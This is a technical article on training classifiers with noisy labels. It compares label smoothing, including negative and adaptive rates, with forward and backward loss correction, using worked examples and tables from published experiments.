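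Forward correction can keep an advantage over plain training even when the correct label remains the most common one. By the theorem, the memorised answers should be the same with and without correction at 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10. But in the experiments in *DivideMix*, forward correction reached a final accuracy of 83.1% after 300 epochs, against 72.3% for plain training. This is probably because networks learn systematic errors as a pattern, as well as memorising individual labels, and forward correction can still remove the pattern. The advantage is not reliable. When Bae and colleagues gave forward correction the exact matrix on CIFAR-10, it averaged 70.7% at the same noise rate, against 69.7% for plain training. At 20% noise it averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation between runs of almost 12 points, while plain training averaged 78.4%.

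## Label smoothing and why it can help

Like forward correction, label smoothing gives the network a softer target than a single certain class, but it needs no noise matrix and treats every example alike. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to keep image classifiers from becoming overconfident, not to deal with wrong labels. At first sight, it seems likely to make the effect of wrong labels worse.

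### The formula and what it changes

In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with an even spread over all K classes:

target for class k = (1 − r) · (1 if k is the recorded class, otherwise 0) + r/K

The smoothing rate r is the weight given to an even spread over all classes, and the original label keeps the remaining weight, 1 − r. With three classes and r = 0.3, smoothing multiplies the original label by 0.7 and adds 0.1 to each class, so a label of class 1 changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

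The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the prediction, so the gradient still depends on the difference between the two. Without smoothing, that difference never reaches zero for finite scores, so training keeps raising the recorded class's score relative to the others. Szegedy and colleagues argued that a network giving full probability to every training label may not do well on new inputs, and that large gaps between scores make it slow to adapt.

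With smoothing, the gradient reaches zero when the prediction equals the target. In the example, this happens when the recorded class's score is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, above each of the others. In general the gap is log(1 + K(1 − r)/r), which is about 4.5 for ten classes and r = 0.1. If the network becomes more confident than that, training reduces the gap.

On clean data, label smoothing helps calibration more than accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues gained about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet with r = 0.1. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports accuracy rising from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and no change on ImageNet with a later network. But smoothing with r = 0.05 cut the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar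 confidence.

A network can still memorise wrong labels when they are smoothed. Suppose a picture of class 1 is labelled as class 2, so that its smoothed target is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The loss is 0.64 if the network predicts this target exactly, and 2.09 if it predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which favours the true class. A network that can fit every picture separately will therefore repeat every wrong label, with a confidence of 0.8 instead of 1.

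During training, too, smoothing treats right and wrong labels alike. In the example, it subtracts 0.2 from the pull of every recorded label. Forward correction, by contrast, mainly weakens the pull of labels that contradict a confident prediction.

### Why smoothing looks like the wrong remedy

Szegedy and colleagues also interpret the smoothed target as the distribution you get by keeping the recorded label with probability 1 − r and otherwise drawing a new one at random from all K classes. With three classes and r = 0.3, this relabelling makes 20% of the labels wrong, the same symmetric noise as in the running example.

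On average, then, smoothing a noisy data set adds more noise. In the example, a picture that certainly belongs to class 1 has noisy class probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Smoothing at r = 0.3 changes the average target to (0.66, 0.17, 0.17), as if 34% of the labels were wrong.

Label noise also has effects beyond its average, however. A wrong label stays with its picture in every epoch, so the network can memorise it, while smoothing adds the same spread to every label and creates no new errors to memorise. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, tested a method in between. They started from clean labels and randomly redrew a share of them each time the network processed a batch, so no error stayed with its picture. On MNIST, this lowered a small network's test error from 0.86% to 0.66%, and from 10.92% to 6.38% when it was trained on only 600 digits.

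The expected gradient in this method equals the gradient from smoothed labels. Yet in the same experiments, smoothed labels gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, so two methods with equal expected gradients can evidently produce different networks.

Smoothing looks even worse when compared with backward correction. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) write both methods in the same form. Each method replaces ℓ, the vector of losses for each possible label, with Mℓ, and the two differ only in the K × K matrix M. In the table, I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and α = Kε/(K − 1), where ε is the rate of symmetric noise. The last column gives the weights for a recorded label of class 1, with r = 0.3 and ε = 0.2.

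| Method | M | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | I | (1, 0, 0) |
| Label smoothing | (1 − r) I + (r/K) J | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Backward correction | (I − (α/K) J) / (1 − α) | (1.286, −0.143, −0.143) |

The last row is the inverse of the noise matrix from the discussion of backward correction. Smoothing at r = α multiplies the losses by the noise matrix itself, but an unbiased loss would require multiplying by the inverse. In the example, backward correction is the same as smoothing at a rate of about −0.43. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) studies such negative rates as a separate method.

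The two signs have opposite effects on a confident network. The next table gives the loss for a label of class 1 as the prediction becomes more certain.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.11 | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.002 | 1.38 | −1.97 |

Smoothing penalises growing confidence, and backward correction rewards it without limit.

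In the matrix form, if the labels follow the class probabilities p, a flexible network trained on Mℓ with unlimited data learns Mᵀp. In backward correction, Mᵀ turns the noisy class probabilities back into the clean ones. In smoothing, Mᵀp equals (1 − r)p + r/K, which shrinks the gaps between classes but keeps their order for any r below 1. At r = 0.3, probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (0.45, 0.31, 0.24).

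Smoothing therefore does not change the predicted class in this setting. If asymmetric noise has moved the decision boundary, smoothing does not move it back. In the earlier two-class example, where 30% of class 1 was relabeled as class 0, the boundary stays at a clean probability of 0.71 instead of 0.5, whatever the smoothing rate. Any improvement in accuracy from smoothing must come from something the theory leaves out, such as limited data or a limited model.

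### Smoothing as a regulariser

Lukasik and colleagues look for the explanation in the term that smoothing adds to the loss. The smoothed loss is

(1 − r) × cross-entropy for the recorded label + r × average cross-entropy over all K classes

The average loss over all classes does not depend on the example's label, so a wrong label cannot affect it. It is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and it rises without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. It therefore works as a regulariser, a penalty that constrains the model.

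For linear classifiers, they proved that this penalty is smallest when all the weights are zero. The penalty's gradient for each class's weights is the class's probability minus 1/K, multiplied by the input. With zero weights, every class has a probability of 1/K, so the gradient is zero. Since the penalty is convex, this point is a minimum. Smoothing thus pulls the weights of a linear model towards zero, much as weight decay does.

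With squared error instead of cross-entropy, smoothing multiplies every weight by exactly 1 − r if the inputs have a mean of zero. This uniform shrinkage can't improve accuracy, because it leaves the highest-scoring class the same. Under cross-entropy, smoothing shrinks the weights unevenly, so the boundary can move.

Lukasik and colleagues show the effect of label smoothing with two clusters of points in a plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The best boundary is the line through the origin, halfway between them. When they relabelled 5% of the negative points as positive and fitted a logistic regression, the boundary moved towards the negative cluster. Smoothing the labels at rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 moved it progressively back towards the origin. A penalty on the squared weights had a similar effect.

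The boundary moves because the best scores for the two clusters differ in size. At the negative cluster, 5% of the labels are positive, so the best score is log(0.05/0.95), about −2.9. At the positive cluster, all the labels are positive, so the loss keeps falling as the score rises. A linear score that is −2.9 at the negative cluster and much further from zero at the positive one crosses zero near the negative cluster. Smoothing at r = 0.1 limits the positive cluster's best score to about 2.9 and changes the negative cluster's to about −2.3. These are nearly equal in size, so the crossing point moves back towards the middle.

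For unlimited data from these clusters, the boundary would lie at roughly the following distances from the negative centre, as a share of the distance between the centres:

| Smoothing rate | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| Correct position | 50% |

The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but moving the boundary has very little effect on accuracy. The displaced boundary is still about eight standard deviations from the negative centre, so it classifies practically every clean point correctly. The boundary can also move freely because the gap between the classes is wide and empty, whereas if the classes overlapped, the noisy labels near the boundary would help to hold it in place.

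### From linear models to deep networks

The shrinkage proof covers only linear models. Lukasik and colleagues describe the effects in deep networks as complex and leave open the exact relation between smoothing and weight shrinkage.

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi show in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) that label smoothing and a weight penalty differ even in linear models. A weight penalty affects all the examples jointly through the overall size of the weights, whereas smoothing acts on each example's score separately and gives it a finite target. Training with smoothing therefore gathers the scores as tightly as it can around that target. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that the resulting classifier points in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that keeps the spread of scores within each class small relative to the distance between classes. Without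 any penalty, a linear classifier trained on separable data moves towards the widest margin between the classes.

In their simulations, the direction of the weights changed abruptly when they added a small penalty of this kind, then hardly changed as they strengthened it. Only the size of the weights kept changing, which affects confidence but not the predicted class. However, they studied noise in the inputs, so their results don't directly explain what smoothing does about wrong labels.

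Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, come closer to the case of a deep network that memorises. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image data sets, after redrawing between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. With two classes, about half of the redrawn labels stay correct, so between 1.25% and 20% of all labels were wrong. They then measured memorisation and dilation from the features in the last hidden layer. Memorisation was the distance between the training pictures with redrawn labels and the average test picture of the same true class. Dilation was the spread of the test pictures within each class, relative to the distance between the classes.

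Dilation rose roughly in proportion to memorisation, at the same rate with and without smoothing. At a given noise rate, networks trained with smoothing (r = 0.1) memorised less. Their test classes were therefore more compact, and their accuracy was higher in nearly every setting. The exceptions were at very low noise on CIFAR-10.

Nguyen and colleagues also proved a version of this result in a simplified model. The model treats the features as free variables and assumes, based on the experiments, that moving mislabelled examples towards the class of their recorded label spreads out the other examples in proportion. Training then has to balance the two effects. When there is little noise, the other examples are less spread out at the best balance with smoothing than without it. The proof covers two classes, and the model ignores the memorisation of correct labels. The model's explanation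 of why smoothing reduces memorisation also depends on the assumed proportional relation being true.

### Accuracy on noisy image data

Lukasik and colleagues tested label smoothing on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with symmetric noise in the training labels and clean test labels. They describe replacing labels with ones drawn from all classes, including the correct one, so 20% noise probably means that 18% of the labels are wrong on CIFAR-10. The difference is negligible with 100 or 1,000 classes.

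The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For forward correction, the rate is the share of redrawn labels that the method assumes.

| Data and noise | Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 40% | Smoothing | 50.67 | – | 52.86 | 55.90 | 56.49 | 54.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | Smoothing | 37.58 | – | 39.43 | 42.39 | 44.38 | 42.35 |
| ImageNet, 20% | Smoothing | 70.86 | 71.12 | 71.55 | 70.95 | 70.59 | – |
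| ImageNet, 20% | Forward correction | 70.86 | 73.04 | 73.17 | 73.35 | 72.92 | – |

On CIFAR-100, the best smoothing rate added 5.8 points at 40% noise and 6.8 points at 60%, far more than smoothing usually adds on clean data. On ImageNet it added only 0.7 points, while forward correction added 2.5.

Lukasik and colleagues also compared the methods on the smaller data sets at 20% noise, with both the smoothing rate and the assumed redraw rate set to 0.1. The last column shows forward correction with a matrix estimated from anchor points.

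| Data and network | No remedy | Smoothing | Forward | Backward | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 57.06 | 60.70 | 61.29 | 53.91 | 57.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 54.93 | 59.04 | 60.00 | 52.25 | 55.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.44 | 83.95 | 80.78 | 77.23 | 80.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 77.98 | 80.98 | 79.66 | 77.32 | 77.97 |

In every row, smoothing raised accuracy by 3.0 to 4.1 points and backward correction lowered it, although backward correction is unbiased in theory. Forward correction was slightly ahead of smoothing on CIFAR-100 and behind it on CIFAR-10. But a rate of 0.1 is only half the actual noise rate, which puts both corrections at a disadvantage. When Lukasik and colleagues raised the rates, loss correction generally reached the highest accuracy, and even backward correction overtook ordinary training. Smoothing is therefore competitive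 and requires no knowledge of the noise, but it is not the most accurate method when the noise is known to be symmetric.

The estimated matrix made almost no difference to forward correction, probably because the overconfidence described earlier makes the estimate resemble the identity matrix.

### Mislabelled pictures and calibration

Lukasik and colleagues also checked whether smoothing changed what the network learned about the mislabelled pictures themselves, which test accuracy doesn't measure. They looked at the 32-layer network's predictions on its own CIFAR-100 training set, with 20% noise. The figures are percentages of the pictures in each group.

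| Smoothing rate | Correctly labelled: predicts the true class | Mislabelled: predicts the true class | Mislabelled: predicts the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.75 | 39.92 | 17.88 |
| 0.1 | 87.99 | 48.58 | 12.27 |
| 0.2 | 88.27 | 53.01 | 8.32 |

At r = 0.2, the network predicted the true class for 53% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with 40% without smoothing, and it repeated half as many of the wrong labels. The share of correct predictions rose by 13.1 points, while the share of repeated wrong labels fell by only 9.6, so some of the improvement must have come from pictures that the network had previously assigned to a third class.

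With no remedy (first row), the network had memorised fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels by the end of training. It was far from fitting every label, at which point smoothing would change its confidence but not its predictions. The results are therefore good evidence that smoothing slows or weakens memorisation in a fairly small network, but not that it would protect a larger one trained for hundreds of epochs more.

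Smoothing made the network less confident in both the wrong labels and the true classes of mislabelled pictures. Forward and backward correction made it more confident in both, and forward correction raised confidence in the true classes most.

These changes did not improve calibration. On the CIFAR-100 test set, ordinary training had an expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.111. The table gives the error for each method at two rates.

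| Method | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.108 | 0.156 |
| Forward correction | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Backward correction | 0.214 | 0.266 |

At r = 0.1, smoothing lowered the error by a negligible 0.003, and at r = 0.2 it raised the error well above the level of ordinary training. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that smoothing preserves calibration, but this holds only at the lower rate. Smoothing did not produce the large improvement that Müller and colleagues found on clean data, possibly because symmetric noise already lowers a network's confidence and smoothing then lowers it too far.

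### A best rate for a network that fits every label

Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, explain the benefit of smoothing in a different way. They start from a network that has fitted its smoothed labels completely and calculate its loss on correct labels. Such a network gives the recorded class a probability of w = 1 − r + r/K and divides the rest evenly. If a share a of the training labels is correct, its average loss on the correct labels of the same inputs is

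−a log w − (1 − a) log((1 − w)/(K − 1))

This is smallest at w = a, for any number of classes. So the best weight on the recorded label equals the share of labels that are correct. In the three-class example with 20% noise, w should be 0.8, which means r = 0.3. The loss is then 0.64, compared with about 0.74 at r = 0.1 and 0.73 at r = 0.6. Without smoothing, the loss is infinite, because the network gives every wrong label a probability of 1.

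At this rate, the smoothing matrix equals the noise matrix. This choice makes sense for a network that has memorised its labels, although it was puzzling when the aim was to undo the noise. The memorising network is right on 80% of these inputs, and smoothing makes its confidence 80% too.

The account explains a lower test loss and better calibration, but not higher accuracy. The recorded class has the highest probability at every smoothing rate r below 1, so a fully fitted network has the same accuracy whether r is 0.1 or 0.6. The regulariser account, by contrast, can explain a change in the decision boundary, and so in accuracy, but does not predict a best rate.

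The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this division. On held-out images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the test loss was close to the formula's prediction across many noise and smoothing rates. Accuracy on MNIST followed a different pattern and was best at a higher smoothing rate than the loss was. When more than about 10% of the labels were wrong, weak smoothing, with 0.9 or 0.95 on the recorded label, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points compared with no smoothing. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. It also conflicts with the gains on CIFAR at r = 0.1, though the networks and training settings differed, and Chen and colleagues used no weight decay.

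They also found that when they stopped training early, the smoothing rate that gave the best accuracy no longer depended on the noise in any clear way. This suggests that early stopping may make smoothing unnecessary.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* uses a similar account of memorisation to show that smoothing can beat loss correction on rare inputs whose recorded labels are mostly wrong. It measures error as the probability that a prediction drawn at random from the network's output is wrong. For a picture that occurs once in the three-class example, a memorising network trained with forward correction is certain of the recorded label, so its error is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. With smoothing at r = 0.3, the errors are 0.9 and 0.2. Smoothing's advantage on wrong labels depends on drawing predictions at random, because both networks rank the recorded class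 first.

### Training a second network from a smoothed one

In knowledge distillation, a teacher network learns from the recorded labels, and a student network learns from the teacher's class probabilities. These probabilities carry more information than a single label. For a picture of a beaver, the teacher may give some probability to otter and almost none to bus, so the student also learns how the classes resemble each other.

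On clean data, smoothing the teacher's labels can make its student less accurate. In an experiment on MNIST by Müller and colleagues, a teacher trained without smoothing had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Smoothing sets the same target probability for every wrong class, so it draws the examples of a class into a tight cluster and erases most of the differences in how they resemble other classes.

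The result changed when the labels were noisy. Lukasik and colleagues trained teachers on data with 20% label noise, then used each teacher to train a student of the same size. The smoothing rate was 0.1. The table shows the students' test accuracy in per cent.

| Data and network | Plain teacher | Smoothed teacher | Plain teacher, smoothed student | Teacher with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
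| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 63.98 | 64.48 | 63.83 | 66.65 |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 64.31 | 65.63 | 64.50 | 66.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.44 | 86.95 | 85.72 | 86.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 77.98 | 87.10 | 86.98 | 86.88 |

A smoothed teacher gave a better student in all four settings. Under noise, a plain teacher passes on some of the errors it has memorised. Smoothing reduces these errors, which apparently matters more than the detail it loses about similar classes. On CIFAR-100 the gain was only 0.5 and 1.3 points, and forward correction of the teacher gave more. Smoothing only the student's targets had almost no effect there. Distillation itself helped more than smoothing or correcting the teacher. Students of plain teachers scored about 64%, compared with 57% and 55% for networks trained directly on the noisy labels.

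The gains of 6.5 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 are less certain. The two accuracies for a plain teacher's student, 80.44% and 77.98%, are the same to two decimal places as those of the networks trained without distillation or any other remedy. If they are actually the figures for undistilled networks, most of the apparent gain from smoothing the teacher could come from distillation.

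## How much to smooth, when to smooth negatively, and what smoothing costs

No single smoothing rate suits all data. Lukasik and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise at a rate of 0.6. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), a language model trained to grade the difficulty of sentences did best at 0.1 and got worse from 0.15 upwards. *To Smooth or Not?*, by Wei, Liu and colleagues, derives a rate from the amount of symmetric noise, and the rate is negative above a fairly low noise level.

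### The best rate under symmetric noise

Symmetric noise already acts as smoothing. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the labels of a class average out to a smoothed label with rate

s = Kε/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 40% noise, s is 0.44. The labels of a thousand cat pictures then average 0.6 for "cat" and 0.044 for every other class.

Smoothing the noisy labels at a rate r softens them further and leaves the true class with only (1 − r)(1 − s) of its original weight, before the even spread. Wei and colleagues start from r*, the rate that works best on clean data, and look for the r that gives the same average target on noisy data. That requires (1 − r)(1 − s) = 1 − r*, so

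r = (r* − s)/(1 − s) = ((K − 1)r* − Kε)/((K − 1) − Kε)

The formula applies below the tipping point, and r becomes negative once ε exceeds (K − 1)r*/K. With ten classes and r* = 0.1, r is negative above 9% noise.

| Noise rate | Smoothing rate r | Weight on the recorded class | Weight on each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| 9% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
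| 20% | −0.16 | 1.14 | −0.016 |
| 40% | −0.62 | 1.56 | −0.062 |
| 60% | −1.70 | 2.53 | −0.170 |

With three classes and r = −0.3, a label of class 1 becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). The loss is 1.2 times the cross-entropy for class 1, minus 0.1 times the cross-entropy for each of the other two. The network can therefore keep lowering its loss by pushing the other two probabilities towards zero, even when it is almost certain of class 1. As with backward correction, no prediction can match this target, but the targets can average to the correct one over many noisy labels. If 15.4% of the labels are wrong, the average weight on the true class is 0.846 × 1.2 − 0.154 × 0.1 = 1, and the average weight on each other class is 0.

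No single smoothing rate achieves this under asymmetric noise. Wei and colleagues show that when two classes have different noise rates, the loss retains a term that makes the network overconfident in the class with the lower noise rate.

### Which loss corrections are negative smoothing

When r* is 0, the formula gives a negative smoothing rate, which is −0.43 in the three-class example with 20% noise. At this rate, smoothing and backward correction have the same loss on every example under symmetric noise.

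Wei and colleagues go too far in stating that forward correction is also a special case. Their proof assumes that the average forward loss equals the clean loss, but the two losses have only their minimizing predictions in common. Forward correction also adapts each target to the network's prediction, which a fixed smoothing rate can't do.

On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, Wei and colleagues got 74.0% accuracy with forward correction, 71.5% with backward correction and 75.8% with negative label smoothing at a rate meant to match both. The experiment doesn't settle whether the methods are equivalent, because the corrections used an estimated noise transition matrix and a different training schedule, and the smoothing rate was −1.5 rather than the −2 needed for an exact match.

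### Two rules with opposite signs

Chen and colleagues also derived a best smoothing rate from the noise rate, but theirs is positive. At 40% noise with ten classes, their rule gives r = 0.44, while the formula with r* = 0 gives −0.80.

The two rules apply to different networks. The rule by Chen and colleagues is for a network that has memorised its labels and must become less confident to match its accuracy. The formula by Wei and colleagues assumes a network that has learned the average of many labels for similar pictures. That network's accuracy is higher than its confidence, so it should become more confident. Neither adjustment changes the class that its network ranks first, so the theory alone can't determine which smoothing rate gives the best accuracy.

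### Experiments with negative rates

The formula did well on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes. On this dataset, training without smoothing worked best when the labels were clean. Wei and colleagues added symmetric noise to the labels and measured test accuracy, given here in per cent.

| Noise rate | Rate from the formula | Accuracy at r = 0.4 | Accuracy at r = 0 | Accuracy at the formula's rate |
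|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 20% | −0.36 | 83.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| 30% | −0.67 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| 40% | −1.14 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 86.4 |

At each noise rate, the smoothing rate given by the formula produced the best accuracy of any rate tested or came within 0.1 points of it. At 40% noise, it was also the most negative rate tested, so a more negative one might have done better. Smoothing too negatively reduced accuracy on this data set, from 88.2% to 72.4% at a rate of −1.14 on clean labels.

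The results on CIFAR were less orderly. The next table shows test accuracy for a 34-layer network. The asymmetric noise relabels some examples of every class as the next class.

| Data and noise | r = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.9 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 88.9 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.5 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 84.5 |
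| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 30% | 87.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 54.0 | 54.3 | 48.0 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 39.5 | 41.6 | 38.1 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 46.5 |

Negative smoothing was clearly better than positive smoothing under heavy symmetric noise, but the best positive and negative rates tied at 20% symmetric noise. Under asymmetric noise, positive smoothing was better at 20%, and the best negative rate was ahead by only 0.4 points at 30%.

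The best rates on CIFAR don't match the formula. With r* = 0, it gives −0.29, −0.80 and −2 for 20%, 40% and 60% noise on CIFAR-10, but a rate of −6 worked best at all three noise levels. Even on clean labels, the highest accuracy came from a negative rate. Negative smoothing also improves accuracy less than stronger methods do. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues at 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 77.8%, compared with 88.9% for early-learning regularisation.

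### Why negative smoothing needs a trained network

Negative smoothing fails badly when it starts too early. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, a network trained at r = −0.4 from the beginning reached only 19.7% accuracy. Wei and colleagues got 89.6% by training with ordinary cross-entropy for 120 epochs, then at r = −0.4 for another 100. For the second stage they used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of one millionth, compared with 0.1 at the start of ordinary training.

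The gradient suggests why this order works. At r = −6 with ten classes, the weight is 6.4 on the recorded class and −0.6 on each other class. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 cat pictures have wrong labels. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on each picture, then under ordinary cross-entropy the correct labels push the cat score up by a total of 8 and the wrong ones push it down by 198. At r = −6, the totals are about 4,330 up and 320 down. The correct labels still push almost as hard after the network has fitted them, so its response to the patterns that cats share grows stronger.

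But each wrong label also keeps pulling the network's prediction for its own picture towards the wrong class, with a strength of at least 5.4, however well the network has memorised it. Given enough time, the network would therefore memorise the errors more firmly than under ordinary training. The tiny steps of the second stage probably strengthen the shared patterns but leave too little time for the network to memorise the errors this firmly.

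The training loss is a poor guide to whether the smoothing rate is right, because it can fall without limit. On Waveform, a small two-class data set, the loss on clean labels was 0.18. With 10% label noise, it was 0.20 at the formula's rate of −0.25 and −61,893 at a rate of −1.5.

The way Wei and colleagues chose their figures also favours smoothing. For each smoothing rate on CIFAR, they report the better of the two training schedules. Their detailed comparison of the schedules omits r = 0, so the second stage may account for part of smoothing's lead over ordinary training. In their comparison with other methods, they report the best test accuracy reached, which a practitioner couldn't identify without clean labels.

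Negative smoothing can also make a network more confident in its mistakes. Wei and colleagues report low confidence on wrong predictions, but they measure confidence as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the other classes. This measure is lowest whenever the true class has a probability of zero, even if the network is completely certain of a wrong answer.

### Why positive smoothing can still help under heavy noise

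Lukasik and colleagues found that positive smoothing beat no smoothing on CIFAR-100 at 40% and 60% noise, far above the level at which the formula turns negative. Wei and colleagues got the same result. In the table above, r = 0.4 beat r = 0 on CIFAR-100 by 6.2 points at 40% noise and 3.5 at 60%. Negative rates did better than both, but Lukasik and colleagues tested them only through backward correction, with less extreme rates.

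Under the formula, positive smoothing is harmful because it makes an already soft average target softer. The formula omits the benefit of keeping the network from memorising individual labels. That benefit evidently outweighed the harm on CIFAR-100, but not on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, where r = 0.4 was 1.1 points worse than no smoothing.

Positive smoothing is therefore the safer choice for training from scratch. Negative smoothing is worth trying as a second stage if the noise is heavy and roughly symmetric. Wei and colleagues suggest setting r* to 0 and estimating the noise rate. In their CIFAR experiments, the exact smoothing rate used after the first stage made little difference as long as it was below −1.

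### A different rate for each example

A fixed rate softens correct and wrong labels equally. Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, instead set each example's rate to 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the recorded class. Suppose the network predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). With the standard smoothing formula, a label of class 1 gets a rate of 0.1 and a target of (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). A label of class 2 gets a rate of 0.95 and a target of (0.32, 0.37, 0.32), which reduces its pull toward class 2 (target minus prediction) from 0.95 without smoothing to 0.32.

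Ko and colleagues vary the smoothing rate because smoothing makes the network's outputs change less sharply as the input changes. Earlier work had found that uncertain examples benefit when this effect is stronger. They proved that the smoothing penalty is smallest when the features entering the last layer are zero, and that the outputs then become insensitive to small changes in the input as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, raising the smoothing rate reduced both the size of the features and the outputs' sensitivity to the input.

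The full method, ALASCA, attaches extra classifiers to the middle layers and smooths the labels there, which leaves the main classifier's confidence alone. It also averages each example's confidence over many epochs, because a single epoch's value fluctuates too much to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.2% to 88.0% at 50% symmetric noise, and from 74.1% to 81.4% at 40% instance-dependent noise. These gains include the effect of combining several classifiers, so they are not due to adaptive smoothing alone. Another weakness is that the rule applies almost no smoothing to wrong labels the network has already memorised.

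Researchers disagree about which examples need more smoothing. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes one scheme that smooths most where the network is confident, to reduce overconfidence, and another that smooths most near the decision boundary, to address doubtful labels. The paper's own approach learns a distribution over the network's weights, which produces a different amount of smoothing for each example without a separate rule.

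### Lost detail within and between classes

The tight clusters that Müller and colleagues blamed for the loss of similarities between classes also reduce detail within each class. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Smoothing raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%, but reduced the spread of features within each class from 0.331 to 0.254. When they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 74.6% with smoothing and 81.4% without.

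The loss may matter less if the features can adapt to the new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a different network to label every pixel of a scene, and smoothing during pretraining slightly improved its standard overlap score, from 42.1 to 42.4.

Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to a term that lowers the recorded class's score even when another class already ranks higher. Their method, MaxSup, instead lowers the score of the highest-scoring class. It kept the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 81.0%. When a label is wrong, though, lowering the recorded class's score is useful, and MaxSup would lower the true class's score whenever the network predicts that class. Its advantage on ordinary ImageNet labels may therefore not carry over to noisy ones.

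### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

Some systems pass an input to a person when the network's confidence is low. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing weakens this tendency on ImageNet and on street scenes, and that more smoothing weakens it further. When at most 1% of its answers were allowed to be wrong, an ImageNet network trained with smoothing could answer almost nothing.

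They made the task harder by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then kept only the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence.

| Smoothing rate | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

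Xia and colleagues explain the damage through the gradient, which shows that smoothing reduces confidence most in the predictions that are most likely to be right. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the predicted class's score, equal to r times the probability that the prediction is right, minus r/K. At r = 0.1 with K = 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.09 when that probability is 90% and 0.03 when it is 30%.

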